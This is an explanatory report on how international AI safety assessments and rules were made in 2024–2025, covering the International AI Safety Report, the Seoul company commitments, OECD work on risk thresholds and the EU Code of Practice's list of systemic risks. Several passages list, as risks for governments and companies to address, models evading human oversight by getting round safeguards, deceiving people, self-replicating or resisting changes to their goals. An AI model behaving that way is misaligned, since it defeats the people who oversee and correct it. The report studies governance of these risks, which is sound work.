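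Even on Bengio's schedule, the full report barely kept up with AI progress. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, and before the report appeared in January, OpenAI announced test results for o3, a model that was much better than earlier models at programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio did not need a consensus of governments to respond, so he added a note asking readers to bear these results in mind when they read the risk assessments.

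The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise between the two methods, in which an advisory council for a UN report on AI could amend the text by a two-thirds majority, with dissenting opinions noted. No single government could then block a finding, but a large enough group could overrule the scientists.

### Carnegie's criticism and the case for a small process

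The Carnegie paper of August 2024 drew on a workshop that the think tank held with Oxford's AI Governance Initiative in July. Its authors included two contributors to the safety report. Kwan Yee Ng was one of Bengio's writers, and the full report lists Claire Dennis among its secretariat staff. The paper called the interim edition the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks from advanced AI, then listed four limits.

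The Report covered only advanced general-purpose systems, so it left out facial recognition and recommendation algorithms, which were already affecting societies on a large scale. It also covered risks but not benefits, which many countries cared about at least as much. Only a few dozen countries, most of them rich, took part, and the rules gave the Chair full editorial control. The writers used only published sources and had no way to bring in classified or company data or to hear from the public.

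The full report addressed some of this, with more writers, the OECD on its Panel, and reviewers from industry and civil society. But it was still about the risks of general-purpose AI, and governments gained no new power over the text.

Pouget and colleagues thought no single report could fix all four problems, because the remedies conflict. Including more countries and topics would widen political support, but it would also cause delay and create more points of disagreement. Peer-reviewed research is the safest basis for a scientific assessment, but journals are slow, and the companies hold much of the newest data. Independent scientists can judge unconventional sources and describe uncertain future scenarios, but once governments share the drafting, they can bargain over those uncertain passages most easily.

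Governments may ignore a fast report by a small group. The paper warned that a narrow focus on advanced AI risks could look like an attempt to set the world's priorities and could frustrate poorer countries, as well as China and France, which wanted to build up their own AI industries. But British and American officials might resist a wider scope if they thought it diluted the discussion of risk.

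The paper therefore recommended two reports. The UN would produce one through a slow, broad process in which governments helped write the text, as they do at the IPCC. A separate body, controlled by independent academics, would publish an assessment of advanced AI at least once a year. Governments might endorse its list of questions but would have little influence over its conclusions. This second report would resemble Bengio's, but with wider participation and a permanent host outside the British government. The paper considered the OECD, the International Science Council and the network of national AI safety institutes as hosts, and found drawbacks in each.

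Two reports followed, though not quite according to that plan. Britain agreed in January 2025 to keep running the secretariat until the participating countries found a long-term international home for the Report. The UN set up its own scientific panel, which it says produces annual reports and shorter briefs. Bengio also co-chaired the panel's first report, and the panel presented its findings to governments in Geneva in July 2026, according to Mila. Pouget and colleagues had recommended that the two processes share some experts, but warned that too close a connection could compromise the independence of the smaller one.

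## The Seoul commitments and their undefined severe risks, May 2024

The AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced two texts about "severe risks" from frontier AI. The companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments, issued on the first day, did not define these risks. A joint statement by ministers, issued on the second, gave two examples. The ministers hoped to have proposals for shared limits before the next summit, in France, but that summit's declaration contained none.

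### What the companies promised

Nine of the sixteen first signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu from China. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI had joined by 7 February 2025, according to MLex (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that Chinese companies had a separate set of safety commitments, with similar language about testing for severe threats.

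The text that the UK government published has eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes". The first five, under Outcome 1, set out how a company should manage risk:

1. Assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should consider foreseeable misuse and how well the safeguards work.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and monitor how close the model is to them.
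3. Explain which safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds, such as changes to the model's behaviour or better security for its unreleased weights (the numbers that training produces).
4. Set out what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguards can keep the risks below it, the company will not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. Keep investing in the ability to do all of this.

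Outcome 2 covers accountability inside the company, which has to assign people and resources to these tasks. Under Outcome 3, which covers openness, companies should publish how they carry out the commitments, but may withhold details that would increase risk or give away too much commercial information. They should also explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing their risks, so a company could comply by stating that no outsiders do.

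Each company also promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the French summit. The text defines "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not severe risks. A company has to give examples of situations in which its models would pose intolerable risk, but it chooses which dangers to name. The text mentions "societal risks" only as a subject for research.

The Seoul commitments build on the White House pledges and the G7's Hiroshima Code, according to the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Both of those 2023 documents listed risks for companies to examine, whereas the Seoul text describes only a procedure.

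Companies also set the thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, so the United States could expect nine of the first sixteen companies to consult it, and most countries could expect none to. Britain had helped to organise the pledges but was home to none of the companies, unless Google's London-based subsidiary DeepMind counts separately. Thresholds should align with international agreements that the home government has joined, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. But a company may base its thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, which makes it hard to compare thresholds between companies.

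### Who negotiated the text

Little has been published about the negotiations. In the British press release, South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, described the commitments as "established by global AI companies in collaboration with the governments" of the two host countries. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, the director and chief technology officer of Britain's AI Safety Institute, gave the hosts a more active role, writing that "we secured commitments from 16 AI companies". Both accounts suggest that the companies and the two governments held talks, but neither identifies who wrote the first draft or what the companies objected to, so it is unclear whether anyone proposed a list of risks.

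The basic idea came from outside government. METR, an American non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, worked out an early version of what such policies should ask of companies, according to a talk by its staff member Chris Painter, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025). Companies began publishing these policies in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Some signatories had therefore already begun doing what they promised in Seoul. OpenAI's Anna Makanju compared the Seoul commitments to the Preparedness Framework that her company had adopted the year before.

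There is no evidence that academics or civil society groups took part in the negotiations. The press release quotes several, including Yoshua Bengio, Yi Zeng, Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, but they only welcome the finished text. It quotes no trade union or human rights group. Some academic and civil groups attended the summit, according to *AI Seoul Summit* (Jackson, 2024), but the hosts announced the commitments on the opening day.

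Informal influence is possible. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation then based in Oxford, had staff on loan to the British science department and the AI Safety Institute at some point in 2024. It also attended the summit. But GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), which readily promotes the organisation's achievements, does not claim a part in drafting the commitments.

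### Two examples from the governments

Ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative were more specific the next day. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) says that severe risks could come from a model's ability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They could also come from a model's capability or propensity to evade human oversight, such as by getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human permission.

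These examples cover only part of what the EU Code later required companies to assess. The ministers did not mention nuclear or radiological weapons, or cyberattacks, although the Bletchley signatories had been especially concerned about cybersecurity six months earlier. They mentioned manipulation only as a way for a model to escape oversight, while in the EU Code it also includes distorting beliefs or behaviour across large populations. The ministers wanted to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks" and discussed privacy and energy use, but did not call those risks severe.

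Ilott and Leung called the statement a "negotiated text", but there is no public account of which countries asked for which examples. They also made it sound firmer than it was by writing that governments had agreed models "should not exhibit" some capabilities without appropriate mitigations, when the ministers had said only that severe risks "could be posed" by them.

In the statement, ministers also said they would work with companies, civil society and academia to identify the thresholds at which risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as an agreement "to develop shared risk thresholds", but ministers had promised only to try to have proposals ready. China joined the discussions in Seoul but did not sign the statement.

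### The attempt to agree shared thresholds

The OECD did much of the follow-up work. It opened a public consultation on 26 July 2024 with six questions, including whether computing power is a suitable basis for thresholds and what governments should require of systems that exceed them. Only 45 people took part. In September and October, researchers from the OECD, GovAI and Oxford also surveyed experts. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, reported that 166 of the 379 people they invited had responded. The experts rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Five of the statements were about who should set thresholds:

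| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels that include governments, companies, academia, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The least popular of the 98 statements was that companies alone should set thresholds. The Seoul commitments come close to this, because others may give input but the company decides. The experts strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44).

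Respondents agreed much less about how thresholds should work. The proposal that a company must not release a model above a risk threshold received an average score of zero, mainly because current risk estimates are so unreliable. Private-sector respondents were also less supportive of notifying an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.5, against 1.33 for everyone else).

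The survey is a limited guide to world opinion because nearly half the respondents lived in the United States or Britain. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. None of the 13 groups of questions was about which risks should count as severe, so the survey could not have completed the ministers' list.

The researchers presented early results to an OECD expert group on 14 November. According to the OECD's (2025) meeting summary, some members doubted that thresholds suit every case. Thresholds work for speed limits, for example, because the danger rises substantially above a certain speed. Members also separated two questions that discussions of thresholds often confuse: how large a risk is, which can be studied empirically, and how much risk to tolerate, which is a value judgement.

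A week later, Britain's AI Safety Institute and GovAI held an invitation-only conference near San Francisco with about 100 people from signatory companies, academia and civil society. One topic the UK government had suggested was how to set risk thresholds. GovAI reported 51 papers and "several areas of consensus", but no agreed thresholds.

The last meeting before the French summit was a two-hour session outside Paris on 7 February 2025. The programme in the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025) lists speakers from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU AI Office and the OECD's nuclear agency. One model discussed was aviation, where American regulators say that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* records doubts about copying this: frontier models keep changing, there is little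 data on past incidents, and the models have so many uses that their risks are hard to estimate. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The session ended with open questions about how to measure risks and what should happen when a model crosses a threshold.

The summit on 10 and 11 February did not take up the ministers' plan. The news site Transformer obtained a draft of the declaration dated 30 January and observed in *Leaked* that thresholds were "entirely absent". Thresholds were still missing from the version in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which went to delegations on 7 February for adoption at the summit. That version only "notes" the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits.

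France had chosen a much larger event with a wider agenda. It had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, which made consensus harder to reach, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*. The organisers also seem to have had little interest in severe risks. Transformer reported that the summit's head, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* complained that the programme excluded any follow-up from the companies that had promised safety frameworks. That can only be true of the main programme, because two signatories spoke at the 7 February session, an official side event.

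About 60 countries and regional bodies signed the declaration. The United States and Britain did not, Business Standard reported. In Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, Stuart Russell called the declaration's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Six months later, Schuett and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

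### Should the list have stayed open?

The main argument for an open list is that the science is changing quickly. The commitments refer to its "evolving state" and let companies change their approach if they explain why. Makanju welcomed this flexibility, and Hadfield, who had no product to sell, also praised it.

Companies also make different products and worry about different things. On the day of the announcement, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, named disinformation, data security, bias and keeping humans in the loop among "the most pressing concerns". Barnes wanted international "red lines" for dangers to public safety, and it would have been hard to write one list that fit both views.

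These are good reasons not to fix exact thresholds in 2024, when nobody could reliably estimate the risks, but weaker reasons for naming no risks at all. A short list of risks that every company must examine would still have let each company add others. The seven companies that made the White House pledges in July 2023 had already accepted a list of five areas for testing, and all seven also signed at Seoul. The day after the companies signed, governments as different as Saudi Arabia, Kenya and the United States agreed on two examples of severe risks.

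Because the list is open, a company can omit a risk without breaking its promise, and may be tempted to when testing would be expensive or the results embarrassing. Public scrutiny could discourage this, but *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, an early reaction on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that people paid "almost no attention" to what existing company policies said or whether companies followed them. By December 2025, METR had also found published policies from only twelve of the twenty signatories.

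The companies that published frameworks chose fairly similar risks. Participants in the February 2025 session noted that developers often set thresholds for CBRN, cybersecurity and autonomy. The lack of a common list is therefore less damaging than critics might have feared, at least for those three risks. But the participants also warned of groupthink, and wanted companies to regularly reassess their choices against a broader range of possible harms.

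## Who was consulted on the EU Code and the first list of six risks, late 2024

The Seoul commitments let each company choose its own severe risks. The EU Code had to be more specific, because the AI Act left it to identify the types of systemic risk. The AI Office began the work on 30 July 2024 with a call for participants and a public consultation. On 14 November, thirteen independent experts published a first draft that listed six risks.

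Laura Caroli, a former European Parliament staffer, wrote in CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that the AI Office first leaned towards drafting the Code in private. After public and political pressure, it opened the process and even appointed outside experts to lead the working groups.

### The AI Office's starting list

The consultation ran until 18 September, eight days longer than planned. According to the European AI Office's background note, *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act*, the answers would "form the basis" of the first draft. The questionnaire covered transparency and copyright, systemic risk, and how to review the Code later.

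Respondents did not start from a blank page on systemic risk. Question 10, as it appears in the reply from COMMUNIA, a group that campaigns for the public domain, presented a list based on recital 110 and "international approaches". It had seven named risks under two headings:

- **Malfunctions:** harmful bias and discrimination; misinformation and harm to privacy; major accidents; loss of control.
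- **Malicious use:** disinformation; CBRN; cyber offence.

A third heading, "other systemic risks", listed only broad areas of harm, such as public health and fundamental rights. Respondents could answer that the list was comprehensive, that the Code should consider further or more specific risks, or that they didn't know, but none of the options was to remove a risk.

The first two headings match the interim International AI Safety Report, which had separated malicious use from malfunctions two months earlier. They do not come from recital 110. The questionnaire also described CBRN as a "dual-use science" risk, as the Report had done. The AI Office probably borrowed from the Report, though it did not name it. It used "systemic" differently from the Report, applying the word to all seven risks.

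Question 11 listed eight sources of these risks, including a model's autonomy, its access to tools, the way a company releases it, and how easily users can remove its safety limits. Respondents had 700 characters to comment on the sources, but they could also upload one document.

The Commission received almost 430 submissions. The European Commission's *Industry, academia and civil society contribute to the work* (2024) lists the types of respondent, from model providers to rights holders, but not the number of each. The total also overstates how many people considered the risk list, because the AI Office welcomed partial replies and much of the form was about copyright. COMMUNIA, for example, commented on copyright but left the questions on risk taxonomy blank.

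### Who took part

Anyone who wanted to follow the drafting to the end had to apply separately by 25 August. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest to Participate in the Drawing-up* (2024) required model providers to have operations in the EU or genuine plans for them. Civil society and rights holders' organisations needed a presence there and had to show that they represented people the Code would affect. Academics and other experts needed relevant expertise but no link to Europe. A digital rights group with no European office could therefore join only if it qualified as an expert body.

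Nearly 1,000 people attended the online kick-off meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Academics and individual experts made up more than two-thirds, industry 21% and model providers 4%, according to Caroli. That leaves roughly a tenth for civil society, rights holders and everyone else. Foreign AI safety institutes, the OECD and two UN agencies had observer status, and the EU's member states followed the work through the AI Board.

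The participants formed a "plenary" with four working groups, and could join as many as they liked. Each group had one or two Chairs and two Vice-Chairs:

| Working group | Chairs | Vice-Chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| 2. Risk identification and assessment | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
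| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4. Governance | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

Working Group 2 was responsible for the risk list. IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted the Commission's biographies of its leaders. Samwald, an associate professor at the Medical University of Vienna, studies how AI is used in science and medicine and how to make it safe. Ziosi was a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where she worked on standards for frontier AI, and had studied algorithmic bias during her doctorate. Zacherl, an independent systems designer, had helped build the technical research team at Britain's AI Safety Institute after working at DeepMind. None of the three biographies lists expertise in weapons, cybersecurity or human rights law, so the group had to rely on others for much of its knowledge of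 individual risks.

The AI Office chose all thirteen from people who had volunteered. The call set three criteria:

- expertise in the working group's subject
- the ability to do the job, which applicants could show by having led large discussions or summarised many people's comments
- independence, meaning no financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality

Applicants had to declare their interests, and the AI Office said it might publish the declarations of those it appointed. The Commission said it had also considered geographical diversity and gender balance. The positions were unpaid but required weekly work and some intensive periods, which probably favoured people whose employers could spare them.

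### The same people in two processes

At least four of the thirteen also had a role in the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chaired it, Privitera was its lead writer, Schaake was a senior adviser, and Oliver sat on its Expert Advisory Panel. Bengio began work on the Code in October 2024, while he and his writers were still finishing the first full edition of the Report.

The biographies show no such role for the leaders of Working Group 2, but they came from the same small professional circle. Zacherl and Rajkumar had both helped set up Britain's AI Safety Institute, which houses the Report's secretariat. Ziosi's employer and the Carnegie Endowment had held the July 2024 workshop on international AI assessments. Anderljung, of Working Group 4, had been deputy director of GovAI, which worked on the OECD's thresholds survey.

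The AI Office had good reasons to appoint these people. Few researchers knew the evidence on the most advanced models well, and the Act required the Office to consider international approaches. But agreement between the Code and the Report, such as on including loss of control or biological weapons, is less informative because the two groups of experts overlapped. The AI Office had also used the Report's categories in its questionnaire before it appointed any Chairs.

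### Who decided what went in

The call assigned the drafting to the Chairs, who were to "synthesise submissions and comments" from participants. They had to incorporate the submissions where they could, but the finished Code also had to put the Act into practice convincingly. The Chairs could therefore reject a popular proposal if they thought it didn't fit the Act.

Participants were supposed to look for common ground, which the call described as essential for reaching consensus, but it did not define consensus or say what would happen without it. Neither the call nor the Commission's later account of the process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, mentions a vote on the text or on any risk. The closest things to a vote were the ratings participants gave on feedback forms and the "up-votes" they could give questions at meetings, and the Chairs did not have to follow either. Unlike the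 Report's panel members, participants had no right under the call to have a dissent recorded.

The AI Office had more power than the Commission's word for its role, "facilitating", suggests. It selected the Chairs and decided which applicants were eligible. According to the call, Working Group 2 would detail the taxonomy "based on a proposal by the AI Office", so officials supplied the starting point for the list. One Chair was to coordinate the drafts across the groups, working closely with the Office. At the end, the Office and the AI Board would assess whether the Code was adequate.

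Unlike other participants, model providers could threaten not to sign the Code. It was voluntary and would have achieved little without them, so the Chairs had reason to care more about such a threat than about criticism from other participants. Under the call, only providers would have a chance at the closing meeting to say whether they expected to use the Code.

### Unequal access

Providers also had their own workshops with the Chairs and Vice-Chairs in every drafting round. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) justified these workshops by describing providers as the Code's main addressees. The first workshop took place on 23 October under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised to give all participants high-level minutes.

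The first draft drew on the public consultation and this one workshop, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). The working groups met to discuss it only after publication. Providers could therefore discuss systemic risk directly with the drafters before the first list of risks came out, while most other participants had only sent in written answers and attended the kick-off meeting. Caroli called the workshops a "fifth subgroup" and expected the frankest and most relevant exchanges to happen there.

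The most detailed account of what followed is *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 study by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl. Both groups oppose corporate influence on politics, and their study relies partly on anonymous interviews. They counted nearly 400 organisations in the process, about 350 of which had no access to the provider workshops. Fifteen of the companies invited to the workshops, nearly half, were American. Sources told the groups that the other participants never received the promised minutes.

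By these accounts, ordinary working group meetings were much more restrictive. Participants submitted questions beforehand through an online tool, and the AI Office normally took the ten with the most votes. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19 said there was no chat, so people could react to a speaker only with emojis. They could not unmute themselves, and had to apply for a speaking slot before they had seen the document under discussion. The call had said that participants could "express comments during each of those meetings". Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until spring 2025, after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

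It was also hard to find out who else was taking part. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individual participants but did not receive one, so she wrote down the names on her screen and looked them up. Someone else filed a formal request through AsktheEU, a website for obtaining EU documents, for the names of the academics and other experts involved. Those experts were the largest group in the plenary, and without their names outsiders couldn't check who employed or funded them.

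Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also criticised the AI Office's contractors for their ties to technology companies. The consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS formed a consortium that supported the drafting. Insiders said it organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Wavestone had a contract to help French companies adopt a Microsoft AI product. Intellera belonged to Accenture, a business partner of several model developers. Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying members of CEPS. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied conflicts of interest for the European Parliament, told the campaigners that such ties did not automatically amount to a conflict, but could still be a problem "from a political, democratic or representative point of view". The campaigners' study does not show that the contractors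 distorted any summary.

Neither the Commission nor the AI Office answered the campaigners' questions before the study came out, and the study contains no response from the Chairs. Wavestone cited its customers' privacy. In June 2025 the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). They said the Commission had still not responded to their criticism (Table.Media, 2025, *GPAI Code of Conduct*). Later that month, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access in the last stage of drafting.

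Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Providers did make up only 4% of the kick-off meeting, but nobody voted, so talking directly with the drafters mattered more than having a large share of the audience. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaigners that the process could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society at all.

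The evidence for unequal access is strong, and the Commission's own announcements confirm the most important part of it. It is much harder to show that this access changed the first list, because the campaigners' evidence of influence on the choice of risks concerns later drafts, and the November list still included large-scale discrimination.

### The six risks of the first draft

The Chairs had been at work only since October, and they acknowledged in the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that they had not had enough time for detailed proposals. They wrote the rules on systemic risk assuming that only a few models and companies would fall under them, and warned that significant changes might be needed if the number were larger.

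The list is in Measure 6, "Taxonomy". Companies that signed would use the taxonomy as a basis for assessing and reducing systemic risk, and would "treat the following as systemic risks":

| Risk | What the first draft covered | Closest entry in the AI Office's questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Offensive capabilities, such as finding or exploiting software vulnerabilities | Cyber offence |
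| CBRN | Dual-use science that enables attacks with these weapons | CBRN |
| Loss of control | Inability to control powerful autonomous models | Loss of control |
| Automated AI research and development | Use of models to speed up AI development, with possibly unpredictable results | None |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Large-scale manipulation, disinformation or misinformation that threatens democratic values and human rights | Disinformation; misinformation |
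| Large-scale discrimination | Large-scale illegal discrimination against individuals, communities or societies | Harmful bias and discrimination |

The experts had added automated AI research to the AI Office's list as a separate risk, although the questionnaire had already mentioned, under loss of control, models that train other models. They had also combined two earlier entries into persuasion and manipulation, a very broad risk whose examples included election interference, loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge". They had narrowed discrimination to cases that were both large-scale and illegal. A model that gave slightly worse advice to speakers of one dialect might be biased without meeting either condition. Bias in general had moved to another part of the taxonomy, as a possible source of risk.

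The Chairs moved privacy and major accidents from the main list to the examples of further risks that companies "may identify". These examples also included surveillance and other large-scale harm to areas such as public health, democratic processes, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights and economic stability, as well as environmental resources, which recital 110 does not mention. The Chairs did not explain in the draft why they had added or moved any particular risk, or record who had asked for each change.

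Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that the second draft, in December, introduced the split between compulsory and optional risks. The first draft, in November, already had a looser version of the split, using "will treat" for some risks and "may identify" for others. Companies also had some discretion over the six main risks. Under Measure 8, a company would use the list to determine which systemic risks were "particularly relevant" to its model, so it might have argued that one of the six hardly applied.

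The rest of Measure 6 followed the Act's instruction to cover the nature and sources of risks as well as their types. The part on the nature of risks listed eight characteristics that affect how a company should assess and reduce a risk, such as whether anyone intends the harm, how fast it develops and whether it is visible while it happens. For example, a harm that builds up slowly and unseen is hard to catch in a test before release.

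The sources of risk fell into three groups. Dangerous capabilities included deception, long-term planning and self-replication. Dangerous propensities, or tendencies, included bias, making things up and resisting changes to the model's goals. The third group covered a model's circumstances, such as its access to tools, its number of users, the risk of theft and how well society can adapt. Cyber and CBRN capabilities were listed as sources even though the main list already had them as risks, so the distinction between a risk and its source was not always clear.

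Alongside the list of six risks, the Chairs put three open questions to participants:

- What considerations or criteria should determine whether a risk is systemic?
- Which risks should the drafters add to the main list first, judged by those criteria?
- How should the taxonomy deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate images (NCII)?

By asking the first question, the Chairs acknowledged that they had published a list before settling the test for inclusion. They wrote that companies should interpret the taxonomy in light of the Act's definition, but the word "specific" in that definition could still be read strictly or loosely. This made the third question hard, because these images do grave harm, but people can make them with models far weaker than the most advanced ones, so a strict reading would exclude them.

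Participants had two weeks to respond. The working groups met from 18 to 21 November, the plenary followed on the 22nd, and written comments were due at noon on the 28th. Participants rated every measure on the feedback form, a blank copy of which is available as COMMUNIA's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), by choosing one of four options from "removed in its entirety" to "close to where it needs to be". They had only 500 characters, or about 80 words, for each answer on the risk taxonomy, compared with 2,000 characters for each answer on transparency and copyright. Each organisation could submit only one form but could attach documents. The AI Office kept the replies confidential.

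Some participants published their comments. ALLAI's *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024) asked for risks such as job displacement and environmental damage to be added. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* warned that risks with better recent evidence might get too few resources.

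## The tests for putting a risk on the EU list, December 2024

The experts drafting the EU Code published their first list of systemic risks in November 2024 without explaining how they had chosen its six entries. On 19 December, they released a second draft that set out their selection criteria and cut the list to five.

### Replies to the first list

The AI Office received 354 replies to its survey on the first draft, according to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The survey covered the whole Code and the replies were confidential, so outsiders can't tell how respondents were divided on the risk list. The organisations that published their replies disagreed mainly about what counts as enough evidence.

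CDT Europe, a digital rights group in Brussels, argued that the Chairs had their priorities "backwards". It saw no clear evidence that current or imminent models added much to the danger of cyberattacks or CBRN weapons, compared with other technologies, and it called loss of control "fuzzily conceptualised". Discrimination came last on the list, even though researchers had repeatedly found bias in existing models, for example in hiring and medicine. CDT Europe also wanted the Chairs to delete "large-scale" from that entry, because companies might otherwise neglect discrimination against small minorities, and "illegal", because it was unclear how anti-discrimination law applied to these models.

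The group asked to add child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate imagery and invasions of privacy. Its case on privacy fits the Act's definition of systemic risk unusually well. It cited research showing that models memorise more of their training data as their capacity grows, which suggests that the largest models could leak the most personal information.

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, suspected that the list followed the safety frameworks of a few large developers. Those companies would accept risks they had already promised to work on, so the categories were convenient for a voluntary code. Hugging Face thought the list missed the most likely source of large-scale harm, companies using unreliable models in critical settings. Faulty AI-written code could cause a worldwide computer outage like the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, or a model could misjudge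 who was entitled to unemployment benefits. Hugging Face had a stake in what the list included, because many of its users are small developers who would struggle to test for risks that lack shared, open methods.

Some groups mainly wanted a longer list. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, proposed seven additions, including AI companies that become "too big to fail" and society's reliance on a few similar models. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) asked for "fundamental rights violations at scale" to be added to the list, and repeated the request after the second draft.

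Industry wanted to narrow the list. ACT, The App Association, a trade body for app developers, wrote in its reply of 28 November that the Code should cover only foreseeable risks "reasonably related to the intended use cases". It saw no public interest in covering "hypothetical or unlikely edge use cases". Taken literally, this test would remove most misuse from the list, such as using a model to help build a weapon, because companies don't intend such uses. ACT applied the same test to child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery.

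Groups worried mainly about extreme risks had less to object to because the list already included CBRN risks, loss of control and automated AI research.

### The five selected risks

The second draft divided risks more sharply than the first. Signatories would "commit to treating" five selected risks as systemic:

- **Cyber offence:** The Chairs narrowed this to capabilities that could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
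- **CBRN:** They added that a model might significantly lower the barriers to obtaining weapons, and that the entry did not restrict legitimate science.
- **Large-scale, harmful manipulation:** They removed misinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation" of knowledge. They kept election interference and added coordinated manipulation campaigns.
- **Large-scale, illegal discrimination:** They kept both of the qualifiers that CDT Europe had opposed. They also limited the entry to harm from a model's own tendencies, which excluded people who deliberately misuse it to discriminate.
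- **Loss of human oversight:** This replaced loss of control and now included automated AI research.

The narrower entry on manipulation addressed another of CDT Europe's concerns, that vague rules about persuasion and disinformation could lead companies to censor lawful speech.

Signatories would also "commit to considering" a longer list of additional risks. This was slightly stronger than the first draft, under which companies "may identify" such risks. The Chairs had asked in November how to deal with child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate images (NCII), and they now put both on this list. The list also included privacy, surveillance, major accidents, economic stability, the environment and a new entry, "non-human welfare".

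It was unclear how treating a risk differed in practice from considering it. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* argued that the split was hard to reconcile with the Act's definition, which lists fundamental rights alongside public security without ranking them. It also doubted that providers should decide whether something threatens society as a whole. Providers had much to judge even for a selected risk. Romania had just annulled an election over alleged online interference, and the bitter dispute that followed showed how hard it can be to establish that manipulation occurred.

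### The end of automated AI research as a separate risk

Hugging Face objected to the first draft's separate entry on automated AI research, calling such research "not in itself a risk or even a hazard" and at most something that could make other risks worse.

ACM Europe TPC, a committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, also objected. Its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024) asked the drafters to delete the entry, arguing that faster AI development was not a threat to Europe's scientific community.

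The second draft came closer to Hugging Face's position. Automated AI research no longer had its own entry. The Chairs instead made it an example under loss of human oversight and listed it among the capabilities that can be sources of risk. They stated that capabilities "are not risks in themselves", but did not explain why they had removed this entry.

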